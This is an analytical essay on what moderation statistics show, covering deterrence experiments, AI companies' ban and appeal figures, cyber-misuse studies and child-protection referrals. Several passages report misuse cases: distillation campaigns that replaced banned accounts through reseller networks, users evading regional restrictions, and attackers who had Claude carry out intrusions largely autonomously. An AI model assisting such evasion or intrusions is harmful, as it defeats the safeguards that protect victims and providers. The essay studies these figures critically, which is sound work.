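The same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies, so some of the fall could be evasion. Katsaros and colleagues checked for this by reading 100 edited replies. Users had made 37 of them less offensive, but in another 18 they had only disguised a swear word. Users edited 22% of prompted replies, so they disguised a swear word in about 4% of prompted replies, or roughly 0.08 replies per user. Even if the classifier missed all of these, they would explain only about a fifth of the 0.40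 difference. The estimate comes from a small sample and leaves out replies that users disguised from the start, having learned from an earlier prompt what the classifier flags.

Better evidence against evasion comes from people outside the experiment, who hadn't seen a prompt and so had no new reason to disguise anything. Of their responses to the prompted users' replies, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% of their responses to the control group. The difference is small, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the main result, but it suggests that some conversations really became less hostile.

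#### Comments just above a threshold

Withholding a prompt does little harm, but a company may not want to leave dangerous material online for an experiment. It can instead compare users whose posts score just above an enforcement threshold with users whose posts score just below it. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) did this with 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher one it deleted them and warned the user.

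Comments that score just above and just below the deletion threshold are almost the same, so the users who wrote them should also be similar. If those above the threshold break fewer rules afterwards, the deletion and warning are the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity. Facebook's threshold wasn't absolute, because user reports and other systems could also lead to a deletion or prevent one. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and led to 0.05 fewer later violations per user, the effect of a deletion would be 0.1 fewer violations.

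Among users with no recent violations, a deletion led to 0.117 fewer interventions (comments that Facebook hid or deleted) over the next seven days. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so the number fell by about half. Much of this may reflect lower activity, as users also posted about 4.6 fewer comments that week, compared with an average of 13. But over 28 days, the difference in commenting was no longer statistically significant, while interventions were still down by 0.19 per user. The users had apparently returned to Facebook and were breaking its rules less often, at least in ways Facebook could detect.

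The punished users may also have learned what Facebook could detect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the result as deterrence, but they counted violations with the same enforcement system that had punished the users, so their design can't rule out evasion. They also compared deletion with hiding, so the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing could be larger.

In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also led to about 0.9 fewer later interventions against comments by other participants. These participants received no warning and saw no sign that Facebook had removed anything, so neither deterrence nor evasion can explain this. The likely reason is that an abusive comment wasn't there to provoke them.

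#### Warnings on Pornhub

The evidence from Pornhub is closer to what AI companies publish, because it relies on the share of searches that a detector caught. In February 2021, Pornhub began showing UK users a warning when they searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material. In March 2022, it added a chatbot that referred them to Stop It Now, a counselling service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counted about 4.4 million warnings and compared the same month across three years.

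| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, with the chatbot switched off | 0.0875% |

The share of searches that triggered a warning fell by about 20% after the chatbot arrived and rose by 9% when Pornhub switched it off. Scanlan and colleagues describe this as a clear deterrence effect. The rise in 2023 makes a steady downward trend a less likely explanation, but nobody assigned users to the chatbot at random, and Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning that May and June. When the chatbot returned in August 2023, the share didn't differ significantly from its level in the first, warning-only phase, although the later period was short. The data begin in July 2021, when the warning was already in place, so they can't show what the warning achieved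 by itself.

The detector was also changing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation* explains that Pornhub's owner constantly updates its list of more than 28,000 banned terms. Adding terms would raise the share of searches that trigger a warning, while users switching to unlisted words would lower it. The published figures don't separate these effects from a change in how many people were looking for such material.

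Within a session, almost 82% of those who triggered a warning triggered only one. This figure may overstate the warning's effect, because some of them could have searched for a banned term by accident and would have stopped anyway. A session is also tied to a browser cookie, so a person who tried again in a private window would count as someone new. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have moved to other websites.

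Users' contacts with Stop It Now are better evidence of a real change, because people who are only trying to avoid detection have little reason to ask for help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the service's website. The helpline identified another 68 contacts that the warning or chatbot had probably prompted. But some people called only to ask how to get rid of the warning. Many people who stop searching would also never call a helpline, so we can't tell from these contacts how many people the warning deterred.

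### What banned AI users did next

AI companies have published case studies of people who came back after a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Companies commonly and legitimately use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

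The companies got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A count of bans could be very misleading, because 24,000 banned accounts might represent three determined organisations that had not given up. The average account sent only about 670 requests, and many of the prompts looked harmless individually. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts.

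If Anthropic identified these companies correctly, this is good evidence that bans alone didn't deter them, but it is weak evidence about other banned users. The three companies had money and a strong commercial motive, while someone who lost an account for writing abusive messages might not bother to open another. The sample is also biased towards people who return, because users who stop after one ban don't become case studies. Anthropic also had its own interests, since the accused companies are competitors and it used the case to argue for export controls.

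Rules about who may use a model can produce the same pattern. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from using Claude, but the Free Press Journal, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that several had continued to use it through overseas subsidiaries and other indirect routes. Recorded traffic from China could therefore have fallen while these companies kept using Claude.

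OpenAI has also seen banned users return. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The 2026 report of the same name adds that people behind such operations may use different models at different stages of their work. Someone who already uses several models can easily shift more work to another after a ban, but these cases don't show that bans caused such a shift. To show displacement, OpenAI would need to know how much the operation used the other models before and after the ban.

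Companies have some of the information needed to tell deterrence from evasion. Anthropic says that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms in some of the distillation cases, and that it shares technical indicators with other AI labs. But neither its account of the campaigns nor its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which gives the total number of bans, includes a test of deterrence or the share of banned users who return. OpenAI's threat reports can't provide that share either, because they are collections of case studies.

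### How an AI developer could test deterrence

An AI developer could run a version of the Twitter experiment without letting harmful answers through. It would block every flagged request as usual but warn only a randomly chosen half of the flagged accounts about possible bans. It would then compare what the two groups did over the next month.

Counting new flags would not be enough. On Twitter, human reviewers agreed with the classifier on 95% of the replies they checked, but in the running example only about 8% of flags are correct. Suppose that each group has 10,000 accounts, 800 of which really attempted misuse, and that the warning affects both kinds of user:

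| Accounts flagged again within a month | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting misuse | 400 | 300 |
| Harmless | 460 | 368 |
| Total | 860 | 668 |

Repeat flags fall by 22%, but nearly half of that drop comes from harmless users, such as biologists who have become afraid to ask about their own work. Reviewers would have to judge the repeat flags to find this out.

The developer would also have to look for misuse the classifier missed, since the 100 missing accounts may belong to people who now disguise their requests. This is much easier than searching ordinary traffic because about 8% of the accounts in the experiment had attempted misuse. The developer could store all traffic from these accounts, re-score it a few months later with a better detector, and have people review what it flags. If this finds misuse in as many warned accounts as unwarned ones, the warning mainly taught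 people to disguise their requests.

Bans are harder to study because a banned account produces no more traffic. If the developer bans accounts above a certain score, it can compare users just above and just below the threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did. But it has to follow banned users through any new accounts they open, and any user whose new account it can't link to the old one will appear to have been deterred.

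Neither design detects people who move to another company's model. Companies could check for this by comparing how many warned and unwarned users later appear on each other's services, but they would have to exchange data about thousands of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

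## What do counts of banned accounts and referrals to authorities show?

A ban is a more serious decision than a flag, so the number of bans might seem a better guide to the amount of misuse. Anthropic reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. The number then fell by more than a third, doubled, and rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026.

| Half-year | Banned accounts | Change | Rules Anthropic named as grounds for a ban |
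|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | −37% | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | × 2.1 | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | × 7.9 | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |

The grounds Anthropic gave for bans widened partway through the series. In August 2025, it mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026, it had added its terms of service and its rules on where people may use its products. Anthropic may have begun to count new kinds of ban, or it may only have described more fully the rules it already enforced, so the last two figures may not be comparable with the first two. But the new wording can't explain the jump to 11.4 million, because Anthropic was already using it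 when it reported 1.45 million.

### Why did bans rise nearly eightfold?

Anthropic gave no reason for the jump when it published the figure in July 2026. One obvious possibility is that Claude had more users. Without a count of active accounts, revenue is a rough guide to growth. The figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* imply revenue of $3.43 billion in the second half of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, about 4.7 times as much. If bans had grown at the same rate, there would have been 6.9 million, which leaves 4.5 million unexplained.

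But revenue probably overstates the growth in users. Most customers pay according to how much they use, and five of them bring in about a quarter of the revenue. A company that runs more coding agents pays more without necessarily opening more accounts. Anthropic also banned 37% fewer accounts in the first half of 2025 than in the previous six months, even though it earned three times as much as in all of 2024.

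Mass-created accounts could easily explain the entire increase. Someone who opens 1,000 accounts a day with a script would have about 181,000 after half a year, so 55 such operators would be enough. Some accounts may also be banned before they send a message. IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案*, a Chinese article highly critical of the bans, mentions a user who lost a new account after 15 minutes without sending anything. If Anthropic counts such cases, its total includes accounts that never used the model.

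There is little direct evidence of mass account creation on this scale, though. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 would make up only 0.2% of the 11.4 million. Appeals also rose almost as fast as bans, which suggests that not all of the additional bans were of throwaway accounts.

Anthropic also tightened its regional rules in September 2025, barring companies more than 50% owned by firms in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate, as CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reported. An ownership rule is unlikely to produce millions of bans, but enforcement against individual users could. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, Anthropic looks for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer and targets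 services that relay requests through overseas accounts.

The closest thing to an explanation is in the papers Anthropic prepared for its share sale. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports a calculation that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti made from those papers. Users who broke the access rules, by reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, may have brought in 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, or roughly $2 billion. Anthropic says it takes time to find and block such users, and that they keep paying until they are blocked.

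So breaches of the access rules were common enough to matter financially, but we can't infer the number of accounts from the revenue. Ten million people paying $200 each would bring in $2 billion, as would a thousand resellers paying $2 million each. Some enforcement also came too late to affect the revenue figure. Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and owners of Russian accounts reported mass bans in October.

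Better detection may also have contributed, but it is hard to say how much. For example, Anthropic introduced identity checks in the spring but said they applied to "a small number of cases", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

Finally, misuse may also have increased. The total can't show whether it did, because it counts people who wrote ransomware together with people who only broke the access rules, such as a student in Moscow who wanted help with homework. Growth in use and wider enforcement of those rules seem more likely to explain most of the rise than an eightfold increase in dangerous activity. But without the reasons for the bans, outsiders can't work out how much each contributed.

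### Accounts, people and exchanges

The number of active accounts would help, because dividing total bans by it would give a rate. Suppose Anthropic had 100 million active accounts in the second half of 2025 and banned 1.45% of them. If the number of accounts then grew to 500 million, the 11.4 million bans would be 2.3% of them, a modest increase. If it grew only to 200 million, the same bans would be 5.7%. This rate would still be misleading if many banned accounts never became active. The number of sign-ups would then be a better denominator.

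The number of accounts can also exceed the number of people or firms behind them. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). These suspensions would add more than 60 to a count of accounts, although all of the accounts belonged to one customer.

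The number of accounts is an equally poor measure of how much people used the model. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports that between May and July 2026, Anthropic found 151 million distillation exchanges from just over 3,500 accounts. That was about a seventh as many accounts as in the campaigns Anthropic described in February, but more than nine times as many exchanges.

Anthropic could use a small sample to get much of the missing information. If its staff recorded the reasons for 500 randomly chosen bans, they could estimate the share that involved harmful use of Claude to within 4 or 5 percentage points.

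### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

Anthropic has published much more detail about one small group of banned accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company made more than 1,700 times as many bans in the second half of 2025 alone.

The team summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed and how much harm the activity did or could have done. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so that someone who built working malware but had no known victim wouldn't score zero. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and doesn't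 predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this 22.6-point difference, because the margin of error would be about 7 points if the accounts were split evenly between the two periods.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers who use AI are becoming more numerous and more dangerous. A rising share can't show that their number is growing. It shows that they are becoming more dangerous only if Anthropic's chance of catching a high-risk user, compared with a low-risk one, stayed the same. Here is an invented example in which the users don't change at all:

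| | Low risk | Medium risk or higher | Share medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misusers, in each half | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| Caught in the first half | 300 | 150 | 33% |
| Caught in the second half | 300 | 380 | 56% |

In the first half, the company catches 30% of both groups. In the second, it still catches 30% of the low-risk users but 76% of the others, and the share rises as it did in the study. That would be a very large improvement for half a year, so at least some of the shift may well be real. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but don't estimate how much.

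Another difficulty is that the team chose these 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail about them to identify specific techniques. Someone who spends weeks inside a victim's network probably leaves more detail than someone who asks for one phishing email. If Anthropic's investigations became more thorough during the year, the mix of accounts that qualified could also have changed.

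The scores may also have risen because Claude improved. One component of the score is the model's contribution, so a user who made the same requests in both periods could score higher in the second because the answers were more useful. That would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean more dangerous people were using Claude.

Guru and colleagues also cite changes in what people asked for as evidence of a shift. Requests related to finding accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9% and those related to automated data theft by 6.2%, while those related to developing tools such as malware fell by 12%. These changes fit their explanation, but they come from the same selected accounts. They are also much smaller than the change in risk scores, and the median account used 16 techniques in both periods.

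Future comparisons may be even harder to interpret because Anthropic is using the results to improve its detection of techniques associated with high scores. If this works, high-risk accounts will make up a larger share of those it catches, even if the people misusing Claude stay the same.

The study is more convincing about what individual attackers did. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries by having Claude carry out much of the work autonomously. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Even if the sample is unrepresentative, this case shows that a company can't identify its most dangerous users just by counting the techniques they use.

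### Referrals to child-protection authorities

Developers also count the cases of child sexual exploitation they refer to NCMEC, the non-profit that runs the CyberTipline. These referrals cover a much narrower kind of violation than bans do, but Anthropic's figures have still changed in ways that make them hard to compare.

| Half-year | Referred to NCMEC | Unit | Detection methods named |
|---|---|---|---|
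| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash matching, classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash matching, classifiers |

Hash matching reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images, so it can't find new material. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic attributed 12,614 reports to hash matches and 2,018 to a classifier for material that isn't in the databases. Another 193 concerned offences such as grooming or trafficking. (These add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.)

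The classifier therefore accounts for only a small part of the latest rise. Hash matches alone were 2.5 times the entire count for the previous half-year, though this comparison is rough because the unit changed from pieces of content to reports. A match that a person has confirmed is good evidence that someone uploaded a known image, but it doesn't show that Claude produced anything harmful in response.

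The growth in OpenAI's referrals depends heavily on the unit counted. The company sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 a year later, a 79-fold increase, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The number of pieces of content in those reports rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the average report went from more than three pieces of content to about one. OpenAI reports users' requests as well as their uploads, so its totals cover more kinds of behaviour than Anthropic's hash matches.

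### Amazon's million false reports

NCMEC's separate count of reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* presented the increase as evidence of "the growing misuse of AI" to create sexual content involving children.

NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* reported in January 2026 that the "vast majority" of the reports for 2025 came from Amazon's scans of its training data, so most of them had nothing to do with anyone's use of an AI system. Amazon couldn't provide details of where the material came from, which limited its value to investigators.

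Nearly all of these reports were also wrong. Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 reports from its training data. They confirmed 4,376 (0.4%), and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

Amazon's hash-matching tool probably accepted loose matches to avoid missing anything, since Amazon called its approach "deliberately cautious". In a huge collection of ordinary images, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce a million false alarms. Amazon could have prevented the false reports by reviewing matches before reporting them, as it does for its photo storage service, from which it reported 21,437 images in 2025.

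The correction shrinks the 2024–2025 increase in AI-related reports from 22-fold to sixfold. NCMEC counted about 67,000 such reports in 2024. For 2025, HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* gives 1.5 million, while EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a little over 400,000. Amazon's retracted reports probably explain the gap, since subtracting them from the 1.5 million leaves about 406,000.

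Even the smaller figure doesn't measure how often people use AI to abuse children, because many of the reports don't establish what part AI played. A change in the law may also have contributed to the rise. According to Our Rescue's *Children at Risk*, NCMEC attributed much of the overall increase in reports of child exploitation in early 2025 to the REPORT Act, which had widened what US platforms must report.

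But a million false reports don't mean the problem is small. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A count of images is more direct evidence of a rise than a count of reports that merely mention AI, though it also depends on how hard the IWF looks.

### What threat reports add

OpenAI's threat reports mainly describe individual operations. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams and covert influence campaigns. This count includes only networks the company found and chose to report, so it can't be used to estimate how many exist.

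OpenAI also concluded that attackers were using its models to work faster with familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities. The cases support this only for the attackers OpenAI caught, because someone who had gained a new ability might also have been better at avoiding detection.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers cases from the previous nine months. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company warned that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. In one, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The case shows that a safeguard stopped one request, but not how many similar requests got through.

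Other cases show how much harm a few users can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a subscriber, apparently a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Banning this person would add one ban to a total of 11.4 million. Two people Anthropic identified as students in China used groups of AI agents to target about fifty organisations and obtained citizen records from a government agency. Anthropic eventually detected them, but its safeguards didn't stop them in time to protect the records.

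Only one of the cases, a distillation campaign, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. This may be because the stricter safeguards on these models worked, but Fable had also been publicly available for only about two of the nine months, and investigators need time to recognise an operation that spreads its work over many requests. The report also can't include attackers whom Anthropic hasn't detected.

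## What do appeals reveal about wrongful bans?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and some of them belonged to people who had broken no rule. It doesn't publish an estimate of how many bans were wrongful, but since its first report, for the second half of 2024, it has published how many banned users appealed and how many got their accounts back.

| Half-year | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Appeals per ban | Reversals per ban |
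|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.5% | 0.37% |

In the last half-year, appeals grew about as fast as bans, but reversals grew 25-fold, so the reversal rate tripled.

These ratios may compare appeals with bans from a different period. Someone who loses an account in December may appeal in January, and Anthropic warns on its help page that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal. But a backlog can't explain the jump in the reversal rate in 2026. By the end of 2025, 50,300 of the appeals from late in the year hadn't led to a reversal. Even if Anthropic decided all of them in 2026, adding them to the 398,000 new appeals would lower the reversal rate only to 9.4%.

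### Why neither ratio is the wrongful-ban rate

Here, a ban is wrongful if the user hadn't broken any rule that Anthropic enforces with bans. Anthropic itself may consider a ban justified on weaker grounds. An earlier version of its *Usage Policy* allowed it to suspend users if it learned that they had violated the policy. The newer wording allows it to act if it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. A reviewer who asks only whether the suspicion was reasonable will uphold some wrongful bans.

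Reversals per ban would equal the wrongful-ban rate only if Anthropic had rightly banned everyone who didn't appeal. Reversals per appeal would equal it only if people who appeal were as likely to have been wrongly banned as people who don't. Both measures would also require reviewers who never make mistakes.

Here are three invented sets of a million bans. In each, about 3.5% of banned users appeal and reviewers reverse 10.6% of the appeals, as in Anthropic's figures for early 2026.

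| Per million bans | Few wrongful bans | Some | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 3,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 2,700 (90%) | 6,000 (30%) | 10,000 (5%) |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 32,700 (3.3%) | 29,400 (3%) | 25,400 (3.2%) |
| Wrongful bans reversed | 2,565 (95%) | 3,600 (60%) | 3,600 (36%) |
| Rightful bans reversed by mistake | 1,177 (3.6%) | 147 (0.5%) | 152 (0.6%) |
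| Reversal rate | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The wrongful-ban rate is 0.3% in one case and 20% in another, but Anthropic would publish the same numbers in both. In the left column, nearly a third of the reversals are mistakes that return accounts to people who broke the rules.

Two assumptions narrow the range. If reviewers always decide correctly, every reversal corrects a wrongful ban, so at least 42,000 of the bans in early 2026 (0.37%) were wrongful. If wrongly banned users are also at least as likely to appeal as rightly banned ones, wrongful bans are at least as common among appeals as among all bans. In that case, the wrongful share of all bans is at most the reversal rate of 10.6%, or 1.2 million bans. If reviewers instead recognised only half of the wrongful bans that were appealed, and never restored an account by mistake, both limits would double, to 0.74% and 21%.

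Innocent users probably appeal more often than guilty ones, but there could be exceptions. A reseller with hundreds of accounts can appeal every ban with a script, while an innocent person who used Claude occasionally may switch to ChatGPT instead. Users also have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form, which excludes anyone who has lost access to the account. If there were 1.2 million wrongful bans, at least two thirds of those users did not appeal, because there were only 398,000 appeals in total.

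### What legal scholars learned from trials

Lawyers have a similar problem when they try to judge a legal system by who wins at trial, because most disputes never reach trial. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models which disputes do.

In their model, each case's position on a line shows how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff and the defendant each estimate that position, with some error, and use it to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of that chance exceeds the defendant's by more than the extra cost of a trial, measured as a share of the damages.

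Suppose going to trial would cost more than settling, by 20% of the damages. In a close case, the plaintiff might estimate the chance of winning at 50% and the defendant at 16%. The gap of 34 percentage points is more than 20, so they go to trial. In a weak case, the same size of error about the strength of the case might produce estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle. Most cases that go to trial are therefore close. As both sides become better at predicting the result, plaintiffs win closer to half of the trials, however strong or weak the claims are across all disputes. Priest and Klein concluded that nothing about the law or the quality of the claims can be inferred from the win rate.

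*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews these ideas. The claim that trials aren't a random sample of disputes holds in nearly every model and has strong evidence. However, win rates usually aren't close to 50%, and the claim that they are uninformative is largely false. Roughly two thirds of US cases settle, and judges end many others without a trial. Priest and Klein had assumed that about 99% settle, which would make selection extremely strong.

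Selection can also make the cases that reach trial either weaker or stronger than those that settle. Studdert and Mello had medical experts read the files of settled and tried malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't, so weak claims were overrepresented at trial. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century English criminal cases, from a period when judges began to send cases to juries even after the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases that hadn't settled, but only 37% in those that had.

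An appeal against a ban involves no bargaining, so there is no reason to expect a reversal rate near 50%. But users still choose whether to appeal, and are more likely to if they value the account and think they have a chance. If a user considers filling out the form $5 worth of trouble, they have a reason to appeal a ban on an account worth $200 to them when the chance of success is above 2.5%, but no reason to appeal over a $1 account even if they are certain to win.

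The reversal rate can therefore change because different people appeal. If half of the rightly banned appellants in the middle column of the table did not appeal, perhaps because the form became more demanding, the reversal rate would rise from 10.6% to nearly 18% with no change in the number of wrongful bans. Still, a large change is worth investigating, especially if the share of banned users who appeal hardly changes, as happened at Anthropic in 2026.

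### Why did the reversal rate triple?

At the previous reversal rate of 3.3%, the 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 reversals. That leaves about 29,000 to explain.

Anthropic may have made more mistakes. If wrongful bans in the middle column had increased from 0.5% to 2% of all bans, the reversal rate would have roughly tripled. Appeals per ban would also have risen, from 3.1% to 3.5%, because wrongly banned users appeal more often in that example. Anthropic's actual appeals per ban fell slightly, from 3.6% to 3.5%. This is only weak evidence against an increase in mistakes, because an influx of throwaway accounts, whose owners rarely appeal, could easily have offset such a small rise.

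The mix of bans that users appeal may also have changed. A user banned for apparently living in an unsupported country may be able to prove otherwise with a document, but a charge of writing malware is harder to refute. Suppose reviewers reverse 12% of appeals against regional bans and 2.3% of the rest. If regional bans grew from 10% to 85% of appeals, the overall reversal rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.5%, even if Anthropic wrongly banned users no more often than before in either group.

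More generous reviewers could have had the same effect. In the middle column, they would have had to go from reversing 17% of wrongful bans to reversing 60%. The higher rate would then mean that wrongly banned users fared better in 2026, but also that Anthropic had rejected many valid appeals the year before.

Or one faulty detection rule may have banned a large batch of accounts by mistake. If 30,000 of those users appealed and all got their accounts back, the other 368,000 appeals would have led to 12,000 reversals, a rate of 3.3%, the same as in the previous half-year. The best-documented batch from that period was about 60 accounts at Belo in April 2026, and it would take about 500 incidents of that size to produce 30,000 reversals. It is also unclear whether an appeal on behalf of a whole company counts as one appeal or one per account.

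A change in the kinds of bans is the explanation that best fits the other evidence, because Anthropic had widened its regional rules and was looking for people who got around them. But Anthropic doesn't report the reasons for the reversed bans, which would show whether the mix had changed, or their dates, which could reveal a faulty batch of bans.

The next half-year's figures will be harder to compare with earlier ones. According to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*, from 8 July 2026 Anthropic planned to let some users flagged for possible fraud verify their identity instead of banning them. Mistaken flags that users clear this way may never be counted as bans or reversals, so both counts could fall even if Anthropic flags just as many innocent people.

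### Reversals on social platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to contest moderation decisions, so more figures are available on appeals from social media. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. That is about three times Anthropic's rate, but the total mixes account suspensions with removed posts and reduced visibility. A reviewer can judge a single deleted photo in seconds, while a ban can depend on months of activity.

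Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. In its first *Transparency Report* (2025), the Centre said it had ruled against the platform in more than three quarters of over 1,500 decisions. But RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, noted that about two thirds of those rulings were defaults, in which the user wins because the platform didn't supply the disputed content. In the cases it examined, the Centre ruled against the platform about half the time.

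The same problem is larger in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. Even the 59% figure is weak evidence about wrongful bans, because most of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up.

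Account suspensions are the closest comparison with Anthropic's bans, but the Centre could review hardly any of them. It received more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, more than 5,000 of them within its scope. It asks platforms for the last post that led to each suspension, but they usually didn't provide it, sometimes saying they couldn't find it. By the end of March, the Centre had examined fewer than 150 cases and overturned 35% of them.

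With so few cases reviewed, the 35% figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The suspensions that the Centre couldn't review are a bigger problem. The share of the 5,000 that were wrong could be anywhere from about 1%, if the platforms were right about every unreviewed case, to 98%, if they were wrong about all of them. The platforms may also have found it easier to supply evidence when they had a good case, which would make 35% too low.

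So we can't infer Anthropic's error rate from the figure. But it does show that an outside reviewer can disagree with a substantial share of suspensions, and that such a reviewer depends on the company for evidence. The 35% may even make the platforms look better than it should, because some users with obviously good cases will already have won an internal appeal and had no reason to go to the Centre.

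### Bans without an explanation

When Anthropic suspended Belo's accounts, it told the firm that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of policy violations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Anthropic said its team had reviewed the signals to validate the finding, but didn't say what the signals were or which rule the firm had broken.

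Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that the only remedy was a Google form. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reported that Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised more than 15 hours after his post went viral. Molina called the suspension a false positive. If Anthropic's notice was accurate, people had already checked the evidence and repeated the software's error, so another review by the same team might not correct a wrongful ban.

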